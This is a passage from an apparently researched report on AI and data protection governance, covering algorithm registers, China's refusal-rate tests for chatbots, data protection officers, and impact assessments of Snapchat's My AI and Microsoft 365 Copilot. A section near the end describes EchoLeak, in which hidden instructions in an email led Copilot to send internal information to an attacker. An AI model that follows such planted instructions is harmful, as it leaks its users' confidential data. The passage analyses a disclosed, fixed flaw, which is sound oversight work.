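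EFSA seems to have done some of this. Besides the entry, it has an internal system for registering individual uses of AI. It lists this system and its DPIA among the ways it assessed Copilot, and reports that it has prohibited some uses and placed conditions on others. A register may have contributed to this change in conduct, but EFSA doesn't name the prohibited uses or explain whether the registration system, the DPIA or something else led to the bans.

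### Public registers in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States

The Dutch government's Algorithm Register is one of the largest public registers. In *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register*, Janssen (2023) counted about 160 algorithms in it, at a time when the law did not require public bodies to register them. By 5 June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), 513 organisations had joined and the register had 1,450 descriptions, up 40% in eleven months. Public bodies had classed 41 of them as high-risk AI systems, 653 as "impactful" algorithms and the rest, about half, as "other".

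The total doesn't show how complete the register is, because nobody knows how many algorithms Dutch public bodies use. The breakdown by organisation is more helpful. More than 40% of the 342 municipalities had published nothing, including large cities such as Maastricht and Zwolle. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions and Utrecht 45. Eindhoven, one of the country's biggest cities, had published six, while the small municipality of Asten nearby had published 13. Asten probably doesn't use twice as many algorithms as Eindhoven, and more likely somebody there took the job seriously. Only two of the 25 regional public health services had published anything.

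Ministries have pushed for more entries but set modest targets. The health ministry reported in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that its organisations had finished listing and publishing their high-risk systems. Each organisation that used impactful algorithms had to publish at least one by the end of 2025 and could leave the rest until 2026. The economic affairs ministry set a similar target in its own letter to parliament. An organisation could meet such a target by publishing one harmless algorithm and leaving its most troubling one until the following year.

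The entries can also be incomplete. In one Algorithm Register entry, a municipality describes a system that automatically checks the details residents provide when they report a change or apply for something online. The municipality classed the system as impactful but left the impact assessment field empty. The system was still in development, so an assessment may have come later.

Even a full register entry might miss what matters most, which is whether the algorithm's results are right. A description of its purpose and legal basis would be the same either way. In February 2026, Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that justice ministry inspectors had criticised the Dutch probation service for the way it used faulty algorithms to assess whether offenders would commit new crimes. To find such errors, somebody has to check the calculations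 or compare the predictions with what happened.

Britain asks for more detail and has had fewer entries. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in for each algorithmic tool and publish on the government's website. It includes a field for how well the model performs, which EFSA's form lacks. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but only 33 records had been published by January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025).

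The United States has had the opposite problem, with many entries of uneven quality. Federal agencies have had to publish inventories of how they use AI since an executive order of December 2020. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined them in *Artificial Intelligence: Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). Twenty of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five of the 20 had given complete information on every use. By December 2024 the inventories listed more than 1,700 uses, and agencies had marked 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety.

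Under White House guidance from March 2024, an agency had to stop using a system with that last label if it didn't meet minimum safeguards, such as testing in realistic conditions, unless the agency obtained an extension or a waiver. The next administration replaced the guidance in April 2025 but kept a similar rule for what it called "high-impact" AI. Because an agency may have to fix or stop using a system once it is labelled, the inventory can change decisions, but the agency also has a reason to leave off the label.

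These figures measure how many organisations published something and, in some cases, how much of the form they filled in. None of them shows that an entry changed a decision. Good evidence would be a case in which a resident or journalist read an entry and objected, and the public body then altered or withdrew the algorithm. Registers may also have succeeded in a way their entries don't record, if public bodies quietly dropped some systems because they did not want to describe them in public.

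### Two registers with legal force

The EU AI Act and China's rules on generative AI both require companies to register certain systems before offering them, but their registration requirements are very different.

The EU's database will cover high-risk systems, mainly those in areas listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment, education and access to public benefits. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name (the provider) must register it before putting it on the market. Public bodies that use such a system must also register. Most entries will be public, but those on policing, migration and border control will go into a restricted section.

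The provider has to describe the system's purpose, its inputs and how it works, and in most cases attach the instructions for use. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, so the database should contain some information about behaviour. A public body adds summaries of its FRIA and, where it needed one, its DPIA, a requirement that goes further than the GDPR.

A law amending the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The database will probably hold little before then, so there is no record yet to judge it by.

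Lawmakers also argued about which systems the register should include. A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even though it works in one of the listed high-risk areas, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human. Software that sorts incoming benefit applications by document type might qualify. The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register such systems. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports that the EDPB and the EDPS advised against this because it would weaken accountability and public trust. According to *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but simplified the entry. The provider must still document its reasoning before the system goes on sale.

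This registration requirement was worth keeping because the provider judges its own system and saves money if it decides the system is not high-risk. Without an entry, outsiders would have no record to check if the provider got this wrong. But the database will still miss a lot of everyday AI. EFSA, for example, allows only uses of Copilot that fall outside the AI Act's high-risk areas, so those uses would not appear in it.

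China's filing system covers generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion. Before launch, a company must complete the filing and submit the results of a safety assessment. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), published by China's national cybersecurity standards committee, sets the pass marks for the assessment. It became the basis for a national standard that has been in effect since November 2025.

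The 2024 document lists 31 risks and requires the company to prepare three sets of questions:

| Question set | Minimum size | Minimum sample for the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

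The third set stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. It includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a model can't avoid those subjects either. Human reviewers, keyword filters and a classification model each check a sample of answers to the first set. A company should update its questions at least once a month.

The filing almost certainly changes how models behave. A company whose chatbot refuses only 80% of the forbidden questions can't launch it until it has retrained it or added filters so that it passes. No field in a European processing register has that effect. But the changes serve the state's priorities. The first group of risks on the list is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overthrow the socialist system as well as material that other countries also worry about, such as the promotion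 of terrorism. The list also covers discrimination, violations of privacy and the theft of trade secrets.

The tests also have technical limits. The company writes the questions, so it can train its model on very similar ones. With a 90% pass mark, a model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. Grading answers to questions makes sense for a chatbot, but it would miss most of what an assistant with access to a hospital's calendar might do, such as double-booking patients.

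## Have data protection officers changed what organisations do?

Unlike a register, a data protection officer can object to a plan. Some officers have clearly changed decisions. For example, the privacy officer at Homeland Security helped to reshape a travel document. It is harder to say how typical such officers are, because most of the evidence comes from what officers, their employers and their colleagues tell researchers and regulators.

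### What 17,490 questionnaires found

Twenty-five data protection authorities jointly investigated in 2023 whether officers had the position and resources that the GDPR requires. They contacted 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 completed questionnaires, 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from officers, according to the EDPB's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024).

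Six authorities, including the French and Swedish ones, formally investigated a small number of organisations, while others sent the questionnaire to every officer registered with them. One authority processed 10 replies and another 10,257. The EDPB therefore calculated percentages for each authority and took their average or median, so the figures describe a typical country rather than a typical officer.

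In the median country, 46% of officers worked full time in the role and about a third served several organisations. Resources were worst in the public sector. Where authorities questioned only private companies, an average of 91% of respondents considered the officer's resources sufficient, compared with 66% where they questioned only public bodies. Public-sector officers were also less likely to have a deputy (36% against 56%) or a budget (27% against 57%). This is worrying because public bodies hold a lot of sensitive data, and people can't avoid dealing with bodies such as the tax office.

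On independence, a median of 14% of respondents reported that the officer received instructions on how to do the job, which Article 38 forbids. In eight countries the figure was above 20%. Reports of dismissal or punishment were rare, ranging from zero to 4.35% by country.

Conflicts of interest looked more common. In seven countries, more than 20% of respondents said the officer was part of top management, where officers are likely to make the decisions they are supposed to check. A median of 17% said the officer took part in decisions about processing, and 33% said the officer drafted and carried out DPIAs, which is the controller's job. At the hospital, an officer in that position would write the DPIA for the appointment software and then advise the board on its quality.

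Officers also had limited contact with top management. The most common arrangement, at a median of 46%, was to report to top management once or twice a year. In four countries, 30% or more of respondents said the organisation didn't expect the officer to report to top management at all.

Three questions came closer to asking whether officers affect what organisations do. The EDPB gives separate averages for organisations and officers:

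| Answer | Organisations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| The officer is involved in data protection issues 100% of the time | 27.9% | 20.8% |
| The officer always has enough information to do the job | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organisation follows the officer's opinions "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |

Officers gave the less flattering answer each time. Differences between countries may explain part of the gap, since most authorities questioned only one of the two groups. But organisations also had good reason to exaggerate. They were describing their own compliance to a regulator that could investigate them, as the data protection adviser Phil Lee pointed out to the IAPP. Authorities that carried out formal investigations generally received more positive answers than those that ran large anonymous surveys. Only 12 of the 15,108 organisations admitted lacking a legally required officer, although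 the French authority alone had ordered 22 municipalities to appoint one in May 2022.

Even honest answers may not show how much influence officers have. An organisation might follow its officer's opinions "very well" because the officer has learned not to give unwelcome ones. Records of what happened when the two disagreed would help, but a median of only 35% of respondents said that the organisation always recorded its reasons for going against the officer's advice. Another 21% didn't know or wouldn't say.

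Ten authorities found the results broadly positive or satisfactory, while four judged awareness and compliance to be low. Ten authorities opened, planned or continued formal investigations as part of the exercise, and the Croatian authority started 417 enforcement actions. There has been little sign of quick improvement since. In a survey by CEDPO (2024), a confederation of officers' associations, 22% of officers had no written description of their tasks, compared with about 14% in the EDPB's investigation, though the two surveys reached different people.

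### Privacy officers with a say in business decisions

The best evidence that officers can matter comes from interviews with chief privacy officers, the executives who run companies' privacy programmes. They often have more power than a GDPR officer, but no American law protects their independence as Article 38 protects a GDPR officer's.

After comparing the two US agencies, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan studied companies. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, they interviewed American chief privacy officers whom others in the field had identified as leaders. A later article by the legal scholar Ari Waldman puts their number at nine. The project then grew to almost 100 interviews with privacy officers, regulators and other specialists in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and Britain, according to Mulligan and Bamberger's *The Modern Privacy Function*.

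The American officers treated the law as a minimum. They described their work as keeping customers' trust, which meant considering what customers would expect as well as what a privacy notice allowed. The chief executive listened to the most successful officers, who also reported directly to the board. Most officers said that senior executives in each business unit were mainly responsible for privacy there, and some companies placed privacy specialists in the units or added privacy checks to the design process. These arrangements could plausibly change a product, because a specialist who sits with the team building the hospital's appointment software can question the missed-appointment score before anyone has written the code for it.

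The officers credited much of their influence to outside pressure from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had begun to punish companies for misusing data, and from campaigners and journalists. They also credited state laws that made companies disclose data breaches. Some owed their jobs to an FTC case against their employer.

A summary of Bamberger and Mulligan's book *Privacy on the Ground* reports that companies in Germany and the United States had the strongest privacy practices, although the two countries' laws are very different. Both countries had relatively ambiguous rules. In France and Spain, which had more detailed rules, companies leaned towards compliance procedures and did less to build privacy into the business. These findings predate the GDPR, so they apply to older national laws. Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy in Europe* (2013), which presented the first results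 from Germany, Spain and France, called its lessons tentative.

American companies had changed since 1994, when the management scholar H. Jeff Smith published a study of seven of them and found that privacy was an afterthought at best. But FTC privacy enforcement, the breach laws and the new officers all arrived in the same period, so the interviews can't isolate what the officers contributed. And because the researchers picked industry leaders, the interviews show very little about the average officer, though they do show what a good one can do.

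### Engineers who rarely met a privacy officer

Waldman wanted to know whether the officers' ideas reached the people who build products. Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, he interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers, as well as 14 lawyers at private law firms. His *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) draws on 40 of these interviews, with lawyers and with technologists who worked or had worked in the American technology sector.

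Most of the engineers had a much narrower idea of privacy than the chief privacy officers. Some equated it with telling users what would happen to their data, and others with encryption. Few remembered meeting a privacy specialist or lawyer one-on-one about their work. Eleven people recalled hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case in a five-minute video. Many had never come across a privacy checklist or assessment. An engineer who had worked at a large "sharing economy" company said such tools would have been great and might have prevented some problems.

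Former Google employees described a privacy team that had to approve products at the end of the design process, although its members were supposed to work within the design teams. They said the team mostly asked whether a product could be hacked. One recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". In this account, the privacy team's review did not change the product.

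Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) offers an explanation for this. It adds interviews with privacy professionals and companies that sell compliance software, a survey, and observation at industry conferences and webinars. The theory comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to laws against discrimination, and it works in stages:

1. The law sets a vague duty, such as building privacy into the design of a product.
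2. Compliance staff decide what the duty means in practice, and tend to treat it as a risk of lawsuits or fines that the company should reduce.
3. The company creates visible signs of compliance, such as training sessions, audits, checklists and a privacy office.
4. Judges and regulators see these signs at many companies and start to accept them as proof that a company obeys the law.

The result is symbolic compliance, which doesn't require bad faith. Waldman accepts that many privacy professionals work hard to protect consumers, but thinks they face pressures that work against them. Waldman's later book *Industry Unbound*, based on nearly four years of research, develops the argument. According to a review in Jotwell, the book describes how companies redirect the work of well-meaning privacy staff towards collecting more data.

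The theory also casts doubt on parts of the EDPB's investigation. Several of its questions were about hours of training, written job descriptions and reports to the board. All of these can help an officer, but a company that wanted only to look compliant would have them too.

Waldman's evidence has its own limits. About a third of the interviewees in the first project were found through other interviewees, which tends to produce people with similar views, and Waldman doesn't claim that they represent the industry. Engineers also can't report influence they never saw, such as when a chief privacy officer persuades the board to drop a product before any engineer hears of it. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, who interviewed Waldman for TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview*, agrees that privacy law and compliance have significant shortcomings but thinks many privacy programmes are a good thing.

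### Do the two accounts conflict?

Bamberger and Mulligan's findings mostly don't conflict with Waldman's. Waldman does not dispute that chief privacy officers hold the vision they describe, but takes the engineers' accounts as a sign that it has not been fully realised. Bamberger and Mulligan talked mainly to admired officers at large companies, while Waldman talked to engineers at companies ranging from Google to start-ups, some of which may have had no privacy officer. It is therefore unsurprising that the two groups gave different accounts.

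Differences between the firms can't be the whole explanation, though, because Google was a prominent company with money to spend on privacy. Bamberger and Mulligan also told Solove that they had interviewed engineers and others in the same firms as the officers. The simplest reading is that an officer can have real influence over a company's policies but very little over a particular product, and that influence over the product depends on whether anyone brings the policy to the design team.

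The two accounts do disagree about vague laws. Bamberger and Mulligan think ambiguity lets a good officer go beyond the minimum, while Waldman thinks it lets a company decide that paperwork is enough. Both seem possible, and the outcome probably depends on whether anyone outside the company will notice the difference. The American officers said that the FTC and the press strengthened their position, and Waldman found that companies that had faced strong action from regulators were better at building privacy into design. Google doesn't fit this view well, because it had paid the FTC $22.5 million in 2012 and its former employees still described a box-ticking review.

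Companies have since hired more privacy engineers, who specialise in building privacy into software and so might close the gap between officers and design teams. But Samarin, Narla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 privacy engineers in the United States and found that the role was still loosely defined and its place in the organisation varied a lot. Some of these engineers may be close enough to the work to change a design, while others may be as remote as the privacy team that Google's former employees described.

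### What legal protection achieves

Two German cases at the EU Court of Justice show how far the GDPR's protection of officers goes.

In 2018 the company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, saying it was reorganising and would outsource the role. The GDPR only forbids dismissing officers for performing their tasks, but German law requires a serious reason to dismiss any officer the employer was obliged to appoint. Leistritz's challenge reached the Court of Justice, which ruled in June 2022 that a country may give officers this extra protection as long as it doesn't undermine the GDPR's aims. For example, the protection must not cover an officer who is no longer qualified or doesn't do the job.

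Officers' job security therefore depends partly on where they work. In a country without a rule like Germany's, a company that dislikes its officer's objections can dismiss the officer and cite a reorganisation. The officer then has to argue that the objections were the real reason.

The second case concerned an officer at X-FAB Dresden who also chaired the works council, the body that represents employees. The company removed the officer from the data protection role after a regulator objected to one person holding both positions. In February 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that officers may have other duties, but that a conflict of interest may exist if those duties involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. National courts must assess each case individually. Germany's Federal Labour Court then upheld the removal, so the rules on independence, which protect officers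 from losing the post, can also be a reason to remove them.

Some regulators have fined organisations because their data protection officer had a conflict of interest. In April 2020 the Belgian authority fined a company €50,000 because its officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit. In September 2022 Berlin's authority announced a fine of €525,000 against a retail group's subsidiary. The subsidiary's officer was also managing director of two companies that processed data for it, so the officer had to check decisions he or she had made as a manager. The subsidiary had already received a warning but had not changed the arrangement.

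The GDPR allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on data protection officers. The Berlin fine is well below that, but large enough for a company to notice. Some countries don't let their regulator fine public authorities, though, and officers in public bodies reported the worst shortage of resources. The EDPB reports that the Dutch authority had considered the officer's position in several fines, usually as an aggravating factor, but had not yet taken a decision on that issue alone.

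These rules are meant to protect officers from retaliation and keep them from checking their own decisions. They can't make a manager ask for advice, and an organisation can ignore its officer instead of dismissing them. An officer who has a secure job and no conflicts of interest, but meets the board only once a year, may not change what the organisation does.

In the American interviews, the chief privacy officers with the most influence were close to business decisions, and some set company policy on data. Under the X-FAB ruling, an executive who decides how a company uses data would probably have a conflict of interest as its data protection officer. A European company can avoid this by having a privacy executive help make the decisions and a separate officer check them, but a small organisation may struggle to pay for even one good person.

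### Why breach counts can mislead

Comparing breaches, complaints or fines at organisations with and without an officer could easily give the wrong answer, because Article 37 requires an officer where the risks are greatest. If a hospital with an officer has more breaches than a chain of bakeries without one, the likely reason is that the hospital holds thousands of medical files and hundreds of staff open them every day. Officers would look harmful in this comparison even if they had halved the number of breaches.

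Organisations that appoint an officer voluntarily create the opposite problem. About 14% of the replies to the EDPB's investigation came from organisations that said they had done so. These organisations probably care more about data protection than most, and would do better than average with or without an officer. Researchers can't use the EDPB's data to adjust for differences in risk, because the questionnaire didn't ask about an organisation's size or the kinds of data it processed.

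A good officer can also make the breach figures look worse. Suppose hospital staff send 40 letters a year to the wrong patient and report two of them. A new officer trains the staff, who then missend 20 a year and report 15. Reported breaches have risen more than sevenfold even though errors have halved.

A change in German law allows a fairer comparison. Until November 2019, a company generally needed an officer if at least ten people regularly processed personal data by computer. The threshold then rose to 20. Researchers could compare companies with 10 to 19 such people, many of which no longer needed an officer, with slightly larger ones that still did, before and after the change. Complaints that the regulator upheld would be a better measure than breaches that the companies reported. The result would apply to small companies, where the officer is often an outside contractor or has another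 job, and might have little bearing on hospitals.

For larger organisations, it may be more useful to track what happens to officers' advice. A researcher could take 200 written objections from officers and check a year later whether each organisation had changed its plan, dropped it or gone ahead anyway. This would measure conduct directly, and it wouldn't need a comparison group to show how often organisations act on objections. But it would depend on organisations recording disagreements, and in the median country in the EDPB's data, only about a third of respondents said their organisation always did so.

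## What happened when generative AI products were assessed under data protection law?

Assessments of generative AI products have changed how companies handle people's data, what they tell users and how they treat teenagers. They have had much less effect on the text the products generate. The two best-documented cases are Snapchat's chatbot in Britain and Microsoft's office assistant in the Netherlands. Regulators in Ireland and Italy have also acted on AI products but have published less about the contents of companies' own assessments.

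### Five assessments of Snapchat's chatbot

Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023 and launched one on 27 February. The feature, My AI, is a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. Snap wrote five versions of its DPIA in nine months, and the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) gives an unusually full account of them. (The ICO, or Information Commissioner's Office, is Britain's data protection regulator.)

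| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | Snap's first DPIA |
| 27 February | Snap launches My AI for paying subscribers |
| 13 April | Second DPIA |
| 19 April | All UK users get My AI |
| 19 May | Third DPIA; the ICO formally demands every version |
| 26 May | Fourth DPIA |
| 6 October | The ICO provisionally finds the DPIAs inadequate and threatens an order to stop |
| 22 November | Fifth DPIA |
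| 21 May 2024 | The ICO accepts the fifth DPIA and closes the case |

While only subscribers had My AI, about 35.5% of its average daily users were aged 13 to 17. Snap had asked the ICO for a meeting in March and put My AI on the draft agenda, but they did not meet until 20 April, the day after every UK user got access. When the ICO then asked informally for the DPIA, Snap called it a "live document" and offered to answer some general questions about generative AI instead. The ICO got the DPIAs by using its legal power to demand them.

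The ICO's provisional view was that the first four versions did not fully meet any of the four minimum requirements in Article 35(7). Snap had not properly explained how it used conversations for advertising or how long it kept different kinds of data. It had not considered whether people tell a chatbot more than they type into a search box. Its risk assessment was a table of one-word ratings without reasons. Snap had written that the risks were "compounded" for teenagers, but the two versions it wrote before the launches contained no extra safeguards for them. It had also relied on an in-app notice telling users not to share confidential information. It later moved the notice to a support page without explaining why, although users were sharing sensitive information with the chatbot.

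The threatened order would have required Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until the ICO confirmed in writing that a new DPIA met the law. My AI can't answer messages without processing them, so the order would have shut it down in the UK. Snap delivered the fifth DPIA less than seven weeks after the threat, and the order never took effect.

The fifth DPIA was a far better document, but the product changed less. Snap rewrote the notice that users see when they first open My AI, and the new wording reached phones in December 2023. By February 2024, parents could switch My AI off on a teenager's account. Some of the other safeguards that the ICO credited were older. For example, Snap tells OpenAI whether a user is under 18 so that My AI can answer suitably, but it had already described sharing this in a letter of July 2023. The fifth DPIA was the first to explain this safeguard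 properly, which is useful but isn't a change in design.

### Which risks from the answers did anyone assess?

In the fifth DPIA, Snap listed seven risks to users in general. Five were mainly about data, such as someone gaining access to conversations or working out where a user is. The other two were mainly about what My AI writes and how people respond to it. Snap then assessed the risks to teenagers separately, using the 15 principles in the ICO's code on designing online services for children, and identified further risks from My AI's answers.

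| Risk from My AI's answers | Snap's fifth DPIA | The ICO's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Biased, inappropriate, harmful or misleading answers | Assessed as one of the seven risks | Lists the risk without examining Snap's assessment of it |
| Teenagers relying too much on My AI for emotional support or authoritative answers, which could lead to loneliness | Assessed as one of the seven risks | Lists the risk without examining Snap's assessment of it |
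| Content unsuitable for teenagers, including adverts | Rated high before safeguards and medium after them | Describes the rating and safeguards, mainly in connection with advertising |
| Plagiarised answers, and teenagers failing to develop research skills | Assessed, with a safeguard that makes My AI refuse to write essays | Describes the safeguard |

The ICO's risk analysis examined three topics: adverts aimed at teenagers, the large-scale processing of sensitive data, and teenagers' understanding of what happens to their data. The ICO had identified these gaps in October and was checking whether Snap had filled them. It raised the reliability of AI answers once, as an example of a public concern that Snap should have described, and was satisfied when Snap added a section on public concerns.

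The published decision cites no test of how often My AI gave harmful answers or whether the under-18 setting worked. If a 14-year-old asks how to hide the smell of alcohol from her parents, for example, Snap's safeguard is an instruction to the model to answer in a safe and age-appropriate way. Snap could only find out how often the model follows that instruction by testing it with many such questions.

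Snap kept a daily log of issues with My AI's responses from April to June 2023, and the ICO obtained a copy. The ICO's decision mentions the log only in a footnote, to show that My AI was processing data about users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation.

The law allowed the ICO to take a broader approach. Article 35 refers to risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which the ICO itself reads as covering human rights in general, not only data protection. But in most of the decision, the ICO checked whether Snap had considered a question, without deciding whether its answer was right. For instance, Snap had concluded that users would if anything be more tentative with My AI than with older online services. That is hard to reconcile with Snap's internal description of the product as an "AI best friend", but the ICO declined to judge whether the conclusion was reasonable. It also made no finding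 on whether Snap kept data for too long, whether it had a valid legal basis, or whether My AI complied with data protection law more widely.

This approach can be defended, because a regulator would need to know the product as well as the company does to substitute its own view for the company's on every risk. The ICO had also only set out to decide whether Snap had carried out a proper DPIA. It relied on a test from the High Court's 2019 judgment on facial recognition in South Wales, which requires reasonable judgement based on reasonable enquiry, so a company can pass it and still be wrong about its chatbot.

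### A high risk that Snap called a mistake

In all four early versions, Snap recorded that the risk to teenagers would remain "high" after its safeguards, and that it had "accepted" this risk. Article 36 requires a company in that position to consult the regulator before processing starts, but Snap had not done so.

A senior Snap executive said in a signed witness statement that meetings held between 22 and 24 February 2023 had rated the remaining risk as medium, but that somebody had recorded the rating incorrectly in the first DPIA and nobody had noticed the error as it carried over into the next three. The ICO remarked that this seemed at odds with the "careful, thorough and rigorous" process Snap had described, but it accepted the explanation and therefore found no breach of Article 36.

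Either the rating was right and Snap launched a product that it thought was highly risky for teenagers, or the rating was wrong and nobody at Snap read the most important line of the DPIA carefully enough to notice. In the second case, the DPIA had little influence on the decision to launch.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot in the Netherlands

The Dutch government assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot much as it had assessed Office and Google Workspace. Its negotiating unit, SLM Rijk, worked with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and schools, and SURF again hired the consultancy Privacy Company. The first DPIA was published in December 2024 and was 213 pages long. According to the Dutch technology site Computable, it listed four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones.

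SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo to government IT managers, attributed most of the high risks to Microsoft's failure to explain what it did with personal data. It concluded that public bodies could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the law, though small, controlled pilots could continue. SURF gave its members similar advice. PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024) reports that SURF also thought that Copilot was likely to generate incorrect personal data and that users would miss the errors because they trusted it too much.

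Some institutions acted on the DPIA. Eindhoven University of Technology had 50 employees in a Copilot pilot and decided not to offer the product more widely while it waited for the talks with Microsoft, according to *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's Copilot*, an article in the university's newspaper, Cursor. The DPIA therefore delayed a product's introduction, which most DPIAs do not do.

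Microsoft had made no concrete promises by the time of the memo. It then sent SLM Rijk a letter of commitments with a deadline of 4 April 2025. Belghmidi's *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA* reproduces the letter. The table compares the letter with the ratings in Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), which SURF commissioned.

| High risk in December 2024 | What Microsoft committed to | Rating in September 2025 |
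|---|---|---|
| Unclear what data Microsoft collects about the use of Copilot | Give SLM Rijk more detailed categories of data, with their purposes and typical retention periods | Low |
| Incomplete and incomprehensible replies when people ask for their data | Look at ways to improve the format, and provide a reading guide | Low |
| Retention of data about the use of Copilot | Keep diagnostic data for no more than 18 months, with exceptions such as security | Medium |
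| Incorrect or incomplete personal data in Copilot's answers | "Discuss" support for an industry standard, and "investigate" ways for customers to evaluate accuracy themselves | Medium |

Microsoft made checkable promises about its own data practices. Wortell, a company that sells Microsoft services, reports that Microsoft later documented more than 180 categories of data. Microsoft's promises about accuracy in the letter were mostly to hold conversations.

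The new retention policy was only a partial improvement. IBD's *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a briefing from the security service for Dutch municipalities, had said it was unclear how long Microsoft stored people's exchanges with Copilot. The new policy set a clear limit of 18 months for diagnostic data, but Privacy Company still considered this excessive.

The September 2025 update contained two medium risks and nine low ones, and SURF's advice moved from "do not use" to cautious, limited use. The nine risks were low only if institutions wrote a policy on generative AI, chose privacy-friendly settings, blocked Copilot's access to Microsoft's search engine Bing, and monitored the quality of the work people produced with Copilot. Institutions also had to judge each use. De Ranitz, in *Microsoft Update*, describes the joint DPIA as support for the separate DPIAs that each organisation must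 carry out.

SLM Rijk and SURF reassessed Copilot in May 2026 and left their advice unchanged. Microsoft's Kimmijser (2026), in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, reports that the same two medium risks remained. One of them, still unresolved after some 17 months of negotiation with Microsoft, was that Copilot sometimes makes false statements about people.

### Why accuracy stayed on the list

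The accuracy of Copilot's answers, which is part of its behaviour, was assessed in a DPIA because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. If Copilot summarises a hospital's emails and wrongly writes that a nurse was absent without leave, the hospital now holds false personal data about the nurse. If it summarises a pesticide study and leaves out the finding of harm, the accuracy rule doesn't apply, because nobody's personal data are wrong. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* lists invented academic papers and false attributions among the problems in the 2025 update. An invented paper or false attribution counts as personal data when it names a real researcher.

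Microsoft says Copilot supports users and doesn't make decisions for them. According to Kimmijser, users should review what it writes, and organisations are responsible for making sure users understand that it is a generative AI tool. But SURF's original worry was that users trust Copilot too much to notice its mistakes. Asking them to catch those mistakes only helps if training changes how they behave, and no one has published a measurement of whether it does.

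Microsoft did change one aspect of Copilot's behaviour by adding a "Workplace Harm" filter, which is meant to stop Copilot from judging or evaluating employees on the basis of their messages. For example, Copilot should not tell a manager which team member has the worst attitude. Microsoft says it developed the filter in discussions with works councils around the world, so the change can't be attributed to the DPIA. The assessors also had doubts about the filter. Privacy Company wanted customers to be able to adjust or switch off both this filter and one for harmful content, and SURF asked institutions to pass on complaints about incorrect filtering. Filtering can make an answer about a person incomplete, and incomplete personal data were part of the original risk.

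Alongside the DPIA of Copilot, SLM Rijk started a fundamental rights and algorithms impact assessment, which also covers rights other than privacy. The AI Act didn't require this, but SLM Rijk wanted to gain experience with the method. It stopped before finishing because the method was less suitable for a general-purpose system and needed additional ways of evaluating one. This suggests that adding more rights to the DPIA form may not fix its gaps.

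### Did the assessors foresee EchoLeak?

In June 2025, security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot. An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot might read the email, follow the instructions and send internal information to the attacker, even if the employee hadn't clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. A consultant's guide, *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, cites EchoLeak and a separate incident in January 2026 as evidence that Copilot could get past the labels organisations use to protect confidential documents.

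The Dutch summaries from before EchoLeak warned about a different problem. Copilot searches an organisation's files using existing permissions, so SLM Rijk told public bodies to manage access carefully. IBD was blunter, warning that Copilot could reach poorly restricted documents even when the user lacked the necessary access. (The European Food Safety Authority's register entry rules this out, which is only reassuring if the organisation has set access rights correctly.)

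Good permissions would have limited the damage from EchoLeak, since Copilot could only leak what it could read, but they would not have prevented the attack, which worked through an employee who was entitled to see the files. Neither SLM Rijk's memo nor Privacy Company's summary of the September 2025 update, which came out three months after the disclosure, mentions hidden instructions. The full DPIA is 213 pages long, so this doesn't prove that the assessors missed the danger. But the four high risks on which they based their advice all concerned transparency, retention or accuracy.

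### What the Irish regulator found in 180 AI products

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission (DPC) is their main regulator under the GDPR. After reviewing its own work on AI, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced in September 2026 that it had dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. The companies included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and DeepSeek, and the products ranged from language models to facial recognition and agents.

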